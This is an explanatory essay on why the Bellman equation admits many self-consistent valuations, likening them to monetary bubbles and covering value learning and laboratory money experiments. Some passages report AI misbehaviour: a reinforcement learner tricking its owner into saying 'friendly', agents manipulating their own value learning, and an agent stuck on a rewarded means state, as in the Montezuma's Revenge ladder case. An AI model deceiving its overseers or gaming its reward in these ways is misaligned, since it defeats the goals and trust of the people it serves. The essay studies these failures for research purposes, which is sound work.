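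An anchor may determine every value and still take many attempts to use. Pinon and colleagues combine K separate puzzles into one, so that a failed attempt does not show which of the first K choices was wrong. Under their assumptions about the program's initial beliefs, it needs at least 2^(K−1) attempts on average, which is more than 500,000 for 20 puzzles.

### When the learner can avoid the end

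In the walk, the policy, or way of acting, was fixed and always led to an end. A learner that chooses its actions may be able to avoid the end state forever, and then fixing that state's value may not be enough to determine the others. The usual remedy is a condition on the possible policies. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) calls a policy proper if it is certain to reach the end state eventually from any starting point. Under an assumption of this type, the best achievable values are the only solution in which the end state has value 0. Without one, a policy that cycles forever can create a closed set of states with its own free number.

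Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, found this problem in a method that robotics researchers use. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a formal language for rules such as "keep returning to the charger for ever". The method turns the rule into rewards. States that count towards the rule, called accepting states, give a small reward and have a discount factor below 1. All other states give no reward and have a second discount factor. The value of a state is meant to approximate the probability of satisfying the rule. Several earlier papers had allowed the second discount factor to equal 1.

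In an example from Xuan and colleagues, one action leads to an accepting state that repeats forever, and another leads to a loop with no accepting state. If the accepting state has a reward of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, its value satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.9·V, so V must be 1. For the other loop, the equation is V = V, which any number solves. If that number happens to be 2, the learner picks the loop that never satisfies the rule.

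By their theorem, the true values for a fixed policy are the only solution if and only if the second discount factor is below 1, or it equals 1 and every closed set without an accepting state has value 0. Fixing the empty loop's value at 2 would also leave a single solution, but the wrong one. To choose 0, a designer has to know that the loop gives no reward.

#### The gambler who can always wait

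The Gambler's Problem, a textbook exercise that Wang and colleagues analyse, has a reward and still allows false solutions. A gambler holds a fraction s of a target sum and stakes some of it in each round, winning or losing the amount staked. The game ends at 0 or at the target, and reaching the target gives a reward of 1. The true value of s is therefore the gambler's best chance of reaching the target. In a fair game this chance is s, so the values at one quarter, one half and three quarters are the same as in the random walk. If the gambler loses 60% of rounds, these values fall to 0.16, 0.4 and 0.64.

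Without discounting, and with odds against the gambler, the equation allows not only the true values but also any constant C of 1 or more for all sums strictly between 0 and the target. Suppose C is 5. After a small enough bet, the gambler's sum is still strictly between 0 and the target, win or lose, so the average value after the bet is also 5. Betting for the target looks worse, because reaching it is worth only 1. Each sum is worth 5 because the gambler can always put off finishing and still have a sum worth 5 in the next round, so the actual reward of 1 never enters the calculation.

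This is close to a bubble, although the problem contains a reward and a choice of action. Discounting removes the false solutions, since 5 cannot be at most γ times 5 when γ is below 1. Whole-number bets remove them even without discounting, because each loss then costs at least one unit and the gambler cannot avoid both ends forever. Wang and colleagues prove this by considering the amount of money at which a rival solution exceeds the true values by the most. The excess must be just as large after a loss, and after each further loss, until the gambler reaches 0, where the excess is zero. The largest excess is therefore zero, so no rival solution can exceed the true values.

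The escape does not require infinitely divisible money. Wang and colleagues show that giving every state the same large value is self-consistent in any undiscounted problem where rewards come only at the end and every state offers an action that is sure not to end the game. A finite game in which the player may always pass would qualify. An exactly fair game with divisible money has even more solutions, including some that nobody can write down and whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory.

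#### Controlling a machine

Engineers use the Bellman equation with costs instead of rewards, so the lowest value is best. An invented example shows what can happen when the state is a continuous quantity. A machine is a distance x from its target position, and the distance doubles at each step unless a motor pushes it back. A push of size u costs u², and being off target costs nothing. The equation for the lowest total cost J is:

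J(x) = the minimum over u of [u² + J(2x + u)]

One solution is J(x) = 0. The motor never pushes, so the cost is zero, and the machine moves farther and farther from its target. Another is J(x) = 3x². The motor pushes back by 1.5x at each step, which halves the distance to the target each time, and the costs add up to 3x². Both solutions give the target position a value of 0, so fixing that value doesn't rule out either one. The first is right if only cost matters, and the second is right if the machine has to reach its target, but the equation doesn't include that requirement.

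*Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) examines this ambiguity in general. In problems without randomness, every non-negative solution that gives the end state a value of 0 lies between a smallest and a largest one. The smallest is the lowest cost of any policy. In linear problems such as the machine, the largest corresponds to the lowest cost of any linear controller that keeps the system stable. In 2017, the complete set of solutions was still an open question even for linear systems with quadratic costs.

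*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) reports that the Bellman equation for a linear system has at least C(2n, n) solutions, where n is the number of quantities that describe the state and C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. The minimum is 2 solutions for one quantity, 6 for two and 184,756 for ten. Only one solution gives a stable controller.

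The lower bound seems too high in some cases, at least for solutions of quadratic form like 3x². Two machines that do not affect each other have two such solutions each, so the pair has 2 × 2 = 4, not 6. The main point still holds, because a learner that has only the equation cannot tell which of the four solutions is correct.

### Where the parallel with markets breaks

The two equations are identical, so they have the same solutions. But the solutions mean something different for a single learner than for a market, because a market has many traders, scarce goods and resale, and a single learner has none of these.

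Traders keep the pricing equation true by buying and selling, but the learner's equation holds only because a programmer wrote an update that pushes the estimates towards it. If the programmer switches it off, the estimates can remain inconsistent indefinitely without anyone losing money.

Each trader also has to guess what the others will pay later, whereas the learner stores its estimate of the next state's value in its own memory. The equation alone doesn't determine the learner's values, but its starting point and updates do, so it has one definite set of values at any moment.

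A market bubble can grow only so far because buyers have limited resources. Raising a learner's estimates uses up no resources, since storing a value of 4.9 billion takes the same memory as storing a value of 1. The estimates can therefore follow paths that an economy would rule out, unless a designer caps them.

The largest difference is resale. Someone who buys a token for 1 because they expect to sell it for 1.05 is right if it does sell for 1.05, and can then spend the money on food. The expectation helps bring about that price. On the endless chain, a learner moves from state 10, which it values at 9.3, to state 11, which it values at 11.6. The temporal-difference error is exactly zero because 0.8 times 11.6 is 9.3, so nothing prompts a correction. But the learner receives no reward at this step or any later one, so its values are wrong in every state as estimates of future reward, whereas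 the traders' forecasts about the token can be correct at every date.

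## Are learned values beliefs about a target, or only links to other values?

A value function estimates future reward, and the values on the endless chain were wrong because no reward ever came. A value can be wrong in this sense only if it has a target to match. A pure bubble has no such target, since each holder values the asset only for its resale price. What happens to a learner's values after feedback stops depends on which case they resemble.

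### The regress argument

A thing has instrumental value for someone who wants it for the sake of something else, and final value for someone who wants it for its own sake. In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. It came to value its queen more than its knights, but it would sacrifice the queen to win. The queen has instrumental value for the program, and winning has final value.

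Petersen then sets out an argument that no system can learn a final value. Not every change in a system's values counts as learning. If a blow to the head gave somebody better goals, we wouldn't say they had learned them. Learning means correcting something in response to feedback, and feedback measures the gap between how things are and how they should be. So a system that learns a value must correct it against some further standard. The value then only serves that standard, which is the real final value. If the system learned the standard too, the same problem recurs, and the regress can end only in something the system did not learn. Petersen traces arguments of this kind back to Aristotle and Hume.

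According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a reinforcement learner improves its estimates of instrumental values, while its final value remains its fixed reward function. Likewise, under the Bellman equation, the depot and junction on a delivery robot's route have value only because they lead to the reward at the customer's door.

Without rewards, every value refers to another value and the regress never ends. The reward-free equation describes this regress exactly for a value function, but the comparison with bubbles is only an imperfect analogy for reasons and goals in general. A person who accepts an intrinsically worthless banknote still has a final value, the food they will buy with it, while a mind with only instrumental values would have no final value at all.

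### Blending simple goals into a complex one

Petersen thinks that a system can learn a final value in a weaker sense, if the value starts out vague. His example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Scrooge may have given up the goal of hoarding wealth for the goal of spreading cheer, or he may have always wanted to be happy and found out what that involves. Petersen is content to call the second reading learning a final value.

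The system needs something to guide it as it fills in the details, and Petersen proposes coherence, the overall fit among its beliefs and goals. When a person wants some grapes but believes they are out of reach, either the desire or the belief can change, depending on what else the person thinks and wants. Petersen suggests that coherence is the one final goal such a system cannot learn, but adds that no agent could pursue coherence alone, because it needs other goals to make coherent.

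He therefore proposes giving a system many simple final goals and letting it work out a complex goal that unifies them. He calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for blended goals. If designers rewarded a superintelligent machine only for the sight of smiles, it might fill space with tiny smiley faces. Suppose they also rewarded it for laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness, lack of coercion and certain brain scans, with rules for trading these off. The machine might then theorize that one thing, happiness, underlies them all.

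The trade-offs are the weak point. Petersen describes the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia, and makes up scores for three of Raiffa's goals. The last two columns give the weighted average under two of Petersen's weightings.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
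| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

Both weightings are consistent, but they favour different jobs. Petersen argues that people agonise over such choices because they think one combination really would be better for them. On this view, that suggests the simple values add up to a further value, so the right weights can be discovered. The inference seems hasty, since people might agonise just as much if there were no right answer.

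Petersen himself names a "recipe problem". It would be hard to work out which mixture of simple goals produces a friendly complex goal, and after one failed attempt with a superintelligence there might be no chance to try again.

The proposal still faces the regress, because its anchor is the simple goals and the rules for combining them, which the designers supply. The smiles and laughter are also external feedback, so the proposal leaves open what happens to the blended goal when the cameras and microphones fail. That depends on whether the machine has formed a belief about what the signals indicated.

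### The sealed envelope

One of Bostrom's examples treats learned values as beliefs about a target. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the page in an envelope, and gives an AI the final goal of realising whatever values the page describes. The AI has not read the page, but it can improve its guesses by studying the author. "Learning does not change the goal," Bostrom writes. It changes only what the AI believes the goal to be. The regress still ends in an unlearned instruction to follow the envelope, but the AI can learn everything that the instruction leaves open.

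Daniel Dewey had given a formal version in 2011. As the wiki entry *value learning* explains, Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, and assigns each a probability given its interactions so far. It scores an outcome w by the weighted average:

Û(w) = U₁(w)·P(U₁ | evidence) + U₂(w)·P(U₂ | evidence) + …

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, contrasts a value learner with a reinforcement learner. Suppose an owner calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, so it would gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something else it cares about. It gains nothing by tricking the owner, because that would make the word a worse clue.

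In the discussion, one reader objected that a machine cannot tell a label from the thing it labels. The reply was that it can if its model already contains a hidden quality that usually leads the owner to say the label. This answers the objection, but only because the designers build the distinction into the model.

Learning about values also differs from learning about the weather, because an agent's present values affect what it wants to learn. Petersen points out that an agent's plans will look better to it if its utility function shifts towards worlds that are easy to reach. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents that manipulate their learning this way. He finds a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though at the time nobody knew how to build general agents with the required features.

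### What a Bayesian learner does without evidence

For example, such a learner could be a gardening robot that has stopped receiving clues. Its envelope contains either "keep the garden tidy" or "keep it wild", and the robot gives "tidy" a probability of 30%. Mowing is worth +1 if the owner wants the garden tidy and −1 if not, so its expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the robot does not mow.

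Suppose the owner has an 80% chance of buying a lawnmower if they want the garden tidy and a 20% chance if they want it wild. The robot currently gives "tidy" a probability of 30%, so it expects a purchase with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. By Bayes' rule, a purchase would raise its belief in "tidy" to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, and no purchase would lower it to 0.06/0.62, or about 10%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, so the robot's expected future belief equals its present belief.

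A Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, meaning that the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by their probability, always equals its current belief. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) concludes from this that a rational agent has no reason to change its mind merely because it contemplates possible future evidence. If it did change its mind, its original model must have been faulty or incomplete. So when the owner leaves and gives no more clues, the robot stays at 30% and doesn't cut the grass.

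The condition, b = E[b′], has the same form as the reward-free Bellman equation with γ = 1, with the belief in place of the value. Like that equation, it does not determine the starting point. A robot that began at 70% would be just as coherent, and it would mow. The anchor is the prior, the probabilities the learner has before it sees any evidence.

The prior includes not only the 30% but also the 80% and 20%, which determine what a purchase shows. *value learners and wireheading* notes that an agent's conditional probabilities define which actions and observations may change its utility function. If the pool doesn't contain the correct utility function, no evidence can add it. A participant in the reading group asked why anyone should expect the pool to contain an adequate one.

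The text on the page in the envelope is fixed whether or not anyone opens it, so the robot's belief about it can be mistaken, and a clue could still correct that belief. In a pure bubble, by contrast, no hidden fact would show that 1 is the right price and 2 is the wrong one.

The belief can also change in individual runs even when its average across runs stays constant. Suppose a software fault makes the robot invent purchases and non-purchases at the rates it expects, and treat them as real. Each invented event moves its belief, and after enough of them it becomes practically certain of either "tidy" (in 30% of runs) or "wild" (in the other 70%). The average belief in "tidy" stays at 30% throughout, although every run ends in practical certainty without any real evidence.

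Language models don't meet even the condition on averages. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) compared models' expressed confidence, as judged by another model, before and after they reasoned about a question. They then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. A Bayesian would score zero on average. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 rises by 0.04 more on average than one that starts at 0.5.

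They found that many models' beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. This happened in forecasting, in judging academic papers, and on value-laden questions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In forecasting, where the answers eventually became known, higher scores for this tendency were associated with lower accuracy.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the model Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with no outside evidence but with its earlier answers visible. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. This shift is drift, since the only new input was the model's own output. Starting the model off with five answers it had given independently removed much of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average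 is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model had become a coherent Bayesian.

### Reward as evidence about values

In Bostrom's example, the target is written on a page. It is harder to say what the target is for a person who wonders what they value. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell start from everyday remarks, such as somebody saying they thought they wanted a thing until they tried it and were disappointed. People who talk like this have beliefs about their values and revise those beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence for these beliefs is reward, meaning the brain's signals of pleasure and disgust.

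In one example, a person tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. They enjoy the taste and raise their estimate of the dish's value. When they hear that escamoles are ant larvae, they feel disgust and lower the estimate. Then they reflect that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would produce disgust whatever they really valued. The disgust is therefore weak evidence, so they raise the estimate part of the way back. A plain reinforcement learner would have averaged the pleasure and the disgust.

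A sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, asks what these beliefs are about. It argues that a person's values exist exactly to the extent that the reward signals can be summarised compactly as the output of one consistent valuation. A commenter asked whether rats that dislike salt until they are short of it have changed their values, or whether they always valued a stable balance in the body. The reply was that the answer depends on which description compresses the signals better.

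A learner whose rewards have stopped can still hold true or false beliefs about the pattern in its past rewards. But this target is less independent of the learner than the words in an unopened envelope, which exist whether or not anyone reads them. A learner that has never received a reward has no pattern to be right or wrong about.

### Behaviour fits any values

An AI that is trying to learn a person's values usually sees what the person does, and not the signals in their brain. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, argues that behaviour alone cannot identify the values behind it. He splits a person into a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Complete knowledge of how someone would act in every situation fits all of these pairs:

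- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does;
- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing, with the opposite reward;
- a planner that produces the same behaviour for any reward, with a reward that is constant.

More observation doesn't help, because every pair predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong proves that the simplest pair need not be the true one. The strange pairs are either simpler than the sensible one or more complex by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the person, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes a pair.

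So the learner needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. One commenter imagined repeatedly offering a toddler a cupcake and a cricket. At first the toddler eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time they reliably choose the cupcake and smile. If we assume that people get better at repeated choices, this is evidence that the toddler prefers cupcakes. That assumption is plausible, but the learner can't get it from the toddler's behaviour, so a Bayesian learner needs it in its prior.

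In a reply to a comment, Armstrong gives another example, a chess program that protects its bishops at all costs. This behavior is consistent with keeping bishops as a final value, or with overestimating their instrumental value for winning.

### Treating means as ends

Confusing the two can have very bad results. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyse a three-state example in which the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step.

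In the common state the reward is 0, and each step on which the agent tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the means state, where the reward is −1 and the agent can either stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the end state, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. On average, an agent that always moves on spends 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or 0.186 per step, and no policy does better. An agent that stays at the means forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

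Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 1. Under this reward, moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or 0.206 per step, while staying earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1. Given the other two rewards, any reward above 0.198 for the means makes the agent stay.

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as mixing a state's value into its reward. If the degree of conflation is β, the faulty reward is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, up to rescaling or an added constant. The means has a high value because an agent already there has finished the long wait. The table uses β = 0.1 and measures values relative to that of the common state.

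| | True reward | Value | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The agent never goes to the end, even though the faulty reward for it is almost exactly right. Any β above about 0.061 is enough to cause this here. Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the result by showing that, however small the degree of conflation, the agent will end up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

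Theorem 2 describes how a learner could acquire such a reward. A common method fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short sequences of events, on the assumption that people judge only the rewards within each sequence. But people also consider what a sequence will lead to. Suppose they judge this way and each pair compares two single steps from the same state. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the fitted reward is then the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, complete conflation traps the agent whenever M is above about 1.01.

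Something similar has happened in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must use a ladder on its way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. But the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble where the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy, but they have not proved it. Petersen's blended learner might also be at risk, because its designers would deliberately reward it for mere signs of happiness.

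In this failure, the means keeps its faulty reward even though the agent never moves on to the end it serves, because the value that came from that end is now stored as a reward in its own right. The reverse happens in a bubble, where a token loses its price as soon as buyers know there will be no next sale.

Treating values as beliefs doesn't prevent this. Marklund and colleagues do not discuss the case, but a Bayesian learner could be 90% sure of the true rewards in the table and give a 10% chance to the hypothesis that the person wants each state for its own sake, by the amounts in the value column. Its expected reward for the means would then be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96, the same as the faulty reward. If it expected no further evidence, its best plan by its own beliefs would be to stay at the means for ever, which is the worst possible result under the true rewards.

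## Which self-consistent valuation does learning reach, and does it stay there?

A learner starts with some set of values and repeatedly applies its update rule. Both the starting values and the rule affect which self-consistent valuation it reaches.

In an invented example, two states always lead to each other, neither gives a reward, and γ is 1. Any two equal values are then self-consistent. The values start at 10 and 0, and updates alternate between the states. With a step size of 0.5, each update moves one state's value halfway towards the other's.

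| Updates so far | First state goes first | Second state goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| 1 | 5 and 0 | 10 and 5 |
| 2 | 5 and 2.5 | 7.5 and 5 |
| 3 | 3.75 and 2.5 | 7.5 and 6.25 |
| 4 | 3.75 and 3.13 | 6.88 and 6.25 |
| Limit | 3.33 and 3.33 | 6.67 and 6.67 |

If the states update in turn, the value of the one that goes first changes more, because the gap between them is widest at the start. If they update simultaneously with a step size below 1, both values converge to 5. With a step size of 1, each state copies the other's old value, so the 10 and the 0 swap forever.

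Smaller steps make the order matter less. With a step size of 0.1, the two limits are 4.74 and 5.26. But the starting values matter at any step size, and doubling them doubles the result.

Once the values agree, the temporal-difference error is zero and learning stops changing them. But if something else changes one of them, learning won't restore the old values. Suppose a software fault adds 1 to the first state's value after both have settled at 3.33. If the first state is again updated first, both values settle at 3.67. A series of such faults would make the shared value drift, and the learner would have no way to detect the change.

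With γ = 0.9, both values fall slowly to 0 in either update order. If the first state is updated first, they are still 1.78 and 1.72 after ten updates each, and about 0.12 after fifty. The effect of a fault now fades too. Belomestny and colleagues give the general reason. Updating every state at once, with a step size of 1, multiplies the largest difference between any two valuations by at most γ, so all starting points lead to the same valuation when γ is below 1. When γ is 1, the difference need not shrink.

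The same argument applies to the endless chain of states, where bubbles are possible even with discounting. Take γ = 0.8 and the bubble 1, 1.25, 1.56 and so on. A learner that starts with a value of 1 in every state and keeps updating all of them falls toward zero. A learner that starts 1 above the bubble in every state falls back toward the bubble, because each round of updates multiplies its distance from the bubble by 0.8. So learning converges to a bubble if the starting values are within a fixed distance of it across all states. Programmers usually start with zeros or small random numbers, which are within a fixed distance of the zero solution but not of any bubble.

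### Money when people forecast from the past

Under perfect foresight, the small economy with endowments of 3 and 1 moves away from the steady state in which money is worth 1, but it moves towards that state if people forecast from experience instead.

Let m be the value that young people expect money to have next period. The same comparison of cost and benefit as before gives money's value today:

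m(t) = 3m/(1 + 2m)

The simplest forecast is that next period's value will equal last period's. The table shows what happens from three starting forecasts.

| Period | Forecast of 0.01 | Forecast of 0.5 | Forecast of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A forecast of exactly 0 still makes money worthless, but after any positive forecast its value converges to 1. The deviation of 1/m from 1 shrinks to a third each period under learning, whereas it tripled each period under perfect foresight.

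Both versions use the same relation between money's value today and its expected value tomorrow, but they apply it in opposite directions. With perfect foresight, if money is worth 0.5 today, people must expect it to be worth 0.25 tomorrow, and because they are always right, it will be. When people instead forecast from past values, their expectation of 0.25 makes money worth 0.5 today, which raises their next forecast.

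These people make mistakes on the way to 1, and the path becomes self-consistent only when it gets there. In the middle column, for example, young people in period 1 forecast 0.5 for period 2, but the value turns out to be 0.90.

Lucas (1986), in *Adaptive Behavior and Economic Theory*, proposed choosing among the equilibria this way. According to Duffy (1998), in *Monetary Theory in the Laboratory*, Lucas noted that if people's forecasts are weighted averages of past prices and past forecasts, the economy reaches the steady state in the long run. Marcet and Sargent (1989) studied a related economy in which people forecast inflation by fitting a regression to past prices. Evans and Honkapohja later developed a general theory of when such learning converges.

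The main test in that theory, E-stability, compares a belief with what would happen if everybody held it indefinitely. An equilibrium is E-stable if a small error in the belief produces a smaller error in the outcome, so that experience corrects the belief. QuantEcon's online lecture *Adaptive Agents in an Overlapping Generations Monetary Economy* applies the test to a version of Marcet and Sargent's economy. People receive 6 units when young and 1 when old, and the government prints enough money each period to buy 1 unit per young person. This economy has two steady states, one in which prices double every period and one in which they triple.

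If people expect prices to rise by a factor of β, prices actually rise by a factor of (6 − β)/(4 − β). Beliefs of 2.2 and 2.9 produce 2.11 and 2.82, so in both cases people lower their forecast towards 2. But a belief of 3.1 produces 3.22, so people raise their forecast, moving further from 2. In the lecture's simulations, learners who started at 2.99 reached a factor of 2 within 20 periods, while those who started at 3.01 stopped accepting money by about the fifth period. Perfect foresight would have led to tripling prices in both cases.

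Learning can lead to a worse equilibrium, or to none. In an economy QuantEcon describes, where people value holding money for its own sake, learning selects a steady state that is worse for everyone than the alternatives. James Bullard and John Duffy found that in models where people live for four or more periods, regression learning fails to settle on an equilibrium even when it starts near one.

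#### Why a value learner behaves differently

Money that keeps its value forever is still a pure bubble, because its fundamental value is zero. When QuantEcon says that learning "kills the bubble", it means that learning removes the paths on which money loses its value. The permanent bubble remains, and learning even moves people away from valuing money at zero.

A value learner with finitely many states and γ below 1 returns to zero instead. An expected value of v makes the current state worth only γv, so small positive values shrink. In the money economy they grow, because young people want a way to save so badly that a small expected value m makes money worth almost 3m today.

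Regression learning in economics and reinforcement learning are both special cases of stochastic approximation, in which an estimate moves part of the way towards each new, noisy target (Moll, 2024, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*). But their targets differ, so the effect of learning on the value of money is only an analogy for its effect on a value function.

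The economy with red and blue notes, where any division of the total value between the notes is self-consistent, is a closer counterpart to the two-state example with γ = 1. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* simulates people who learn both how much to save and how to split their savings between two currencies. They stop changing the split once both currencies earn the same return, which can happen at any exchange rate. In two simulations that differed only in people's initial decisions, the exchange rate settled quickly but at different levels, a dependence on the past that the lecture calls the "dead hand of history".

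### Students trading worthless francs

Lim, Prescott and Sunder (1994), in *Stationary Solution to the Overlapping Generations Model of Fiat Money*, tested the money economy on business students at the University of Minnesota. They ran four economies, most with 14 participants. In each period, three or four students were "young", the same number were "old", and the rest sat out. Each young student received 7 chips and each old student received 1. Old students could buy chips from young ones with francs, which had no other use.

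In the last two economies, a student's pay for one turn was $1.20 times the square root of the product of the chips kept when young and the chips held when old. Without trade, a student earned about $3.17. In the steady state, each student sells 3 chips when young, holds 4 in both periods and earns $4.80.

A laboratory session has to end, and a known last period should make francs worthless from the start. Lim and colleagues therefore had the students who were sitting out forecast each period's price, with a $2 prize for the best forecast. When the session ended, the average forecast set the rate at which remaining francs turned into chips. (The first two economies used the average price from the last period instead.)

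The table gives the price of a chip as a percentage of its steady-state price. Efficiency is students' earnings as a share of the maximum. Without trade, it would have been 66–70%.

| Economy | Price in first period | Price in last period | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 53% | 125% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 176% | 129% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 300% | 112% | 93.9% |

The fourth economy separates the two theories most clearly. A chip initially cost three times its steady-state price, so francs had a third of their steady-state value. A perfect-foresight path from there would have taken the price to 15 times the steady-state level in the next period and 99 times in the one after, but the price fell.

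This is good evidence against the paths on which money gradually loses its value, but weaker evidence for a particular way of learning. The students' forecasts seemed to follow past prices, but Lim and colleagues did not analyse them formally. Prices also stayed somewhat away from the predicted level. With only three or four sellers in each period, students may have held back chips to push up the price.

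In *Indeterminacy of Equilibria in a Hyperinflationary World*, Marimon and Sunder (1993) ran a similar test in which they kept printing money to buy chips. Inflation tended to settle near the lower of the two steady rates, or somewhat below it, and never followed the perfect-foresight paths towards the higher one. Simple learning models predicted the long-run outcome but missed some of the uncertainty and bias in the data.

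The currency can collapse in the laboratory too. Duffy describes an experiment by Denise Hazlett and Kernen in which the government's purchases rose steadily for ten periods and then levelled off. Inflation kept rising afterwards, and the currency collapsed in two of three sessions with inexperienced students. Students who came back to play again stayed near the lower inflation rate every time.

Experience also matters when players know which round is the last. In a 1989 experiment by Kevin McCabe, which Duffy reviews, players could exchange perishable goods for worthless tickets over six rounds, and everybody knew the sixth was the last. Players still accepted tickets, though less often towards the end. Trade collapsed from the first round only when the same group returned for a third session, after playing the game 45 times. The rules fixed the price at one ticket per good, which may have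 made tickets easier to trust.

Another experiment comes closer to a learner whose feedback has stopped. Marimon, Sunder and Spear (1992), in *Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility*, looked for price cycles that exist only because people expect them. Such cycles appeared only after participants had experienced a series of real shocks, accompanied by a signal with no economic meaning. According to Duffy, the signal seemed to keep influencing expectations after the shocks stopped. So expectations learned from real events can persist after those events end, at least for the length of a laboratory session.

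### Steps that never shrink

A learner may reach a stable valuation and still not stay exactly there. Many learning rules shrink the step size over time, so the estimates eventually settle. With a constant step size, each new observation moves the estimate by the same fraction of the error, however much the learner has already seen.

QuantEcon compares the two in an economy where the government's deficit switches at random between 0.8 and 0. With a constant step size of 0.02, people's savings keep moving around the equilibrium, typically by about 0.04 on a level a little above 4. When the deficit is always zero, the same rule reaches the equilibrium as precisely as the computer can represent it, because every observation then confirms what people already do.

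A reward-free value learner with γ below 1 is like the second case. Its next state may be random, but once it values every state at zero, every possible target is also zero, so random transitions alone can't change those values.

When there is noise, a constant step size can also cause large departures from a self-consistent valuation. In another of QuantEcon's simulations, a government believes that higher inflation reduces unemployment, but only unexpected inflation does. Its only self-confirming belief leads it to choose 5% inflation, which doesn't reduce unemployment because the average would be 5% at any steady inflation rate. With a constant step size, the government repeatedly abandons this belief. A run of chance events makes inflation look less useful, so the government cuts it. Unemployment doesn't rise, which strengthens the new belief, and inflation drops towards zero before climbing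 again.

This government has data on unemployment, so it does receive feedback. But the example shows that a self-consistent belief can fail to last even when it is unique and stable on average.

### Estimates that grow without limit

So far each state has had its own stored number. Large systems instead compute values from shared parameters, so correcting one state's value also changes the values of others. Estimates can then grow forever even when every reward is zero.

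John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a two-state example in 1996. The learner has a single parameter, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and neither gives a reward. The correct values are therefore both zero, and the learner can represent them exactly by setting w to 0.

Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.95, the step size is 0.1, and the learner updates only the first state. Its target is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the error is 0.9 and w rises to 1.09. That would be harmless if the second value stayed at 2, since the first would then level off at 1.9. But the second value is 2w, so it rises to 2.18, and the next target is 2.07. In general:

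w ← w + 0.1 × (0.95 × 2w − w) = 1.09w

The parameter grows by 9% per update and passes 5,500 after a hundred.

Each update to the second state instead lowers w by 2%, because the state's target is 1.9w and its value is 2w. The learner therefore needs at least five updates of the second state for every update of the first to make w shrink. It would get them if it updated each state as often as the process visits it, because the process leaves the first state after one step and then stays in the second forever. The growth in w comes from updating the states in different proportions from those in which they occur. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version gives the two states equal weight and refits w to both targets in each round, which multiplies w by 1.2γ, or 1.14 here.

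Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that the estimates converge if the values are weighted sums of fixed features and the learner updates each state as often as its policy visits that state. Many practical systems do not meet these conditions because they use neural networks or learn from records of another policy's behavior.

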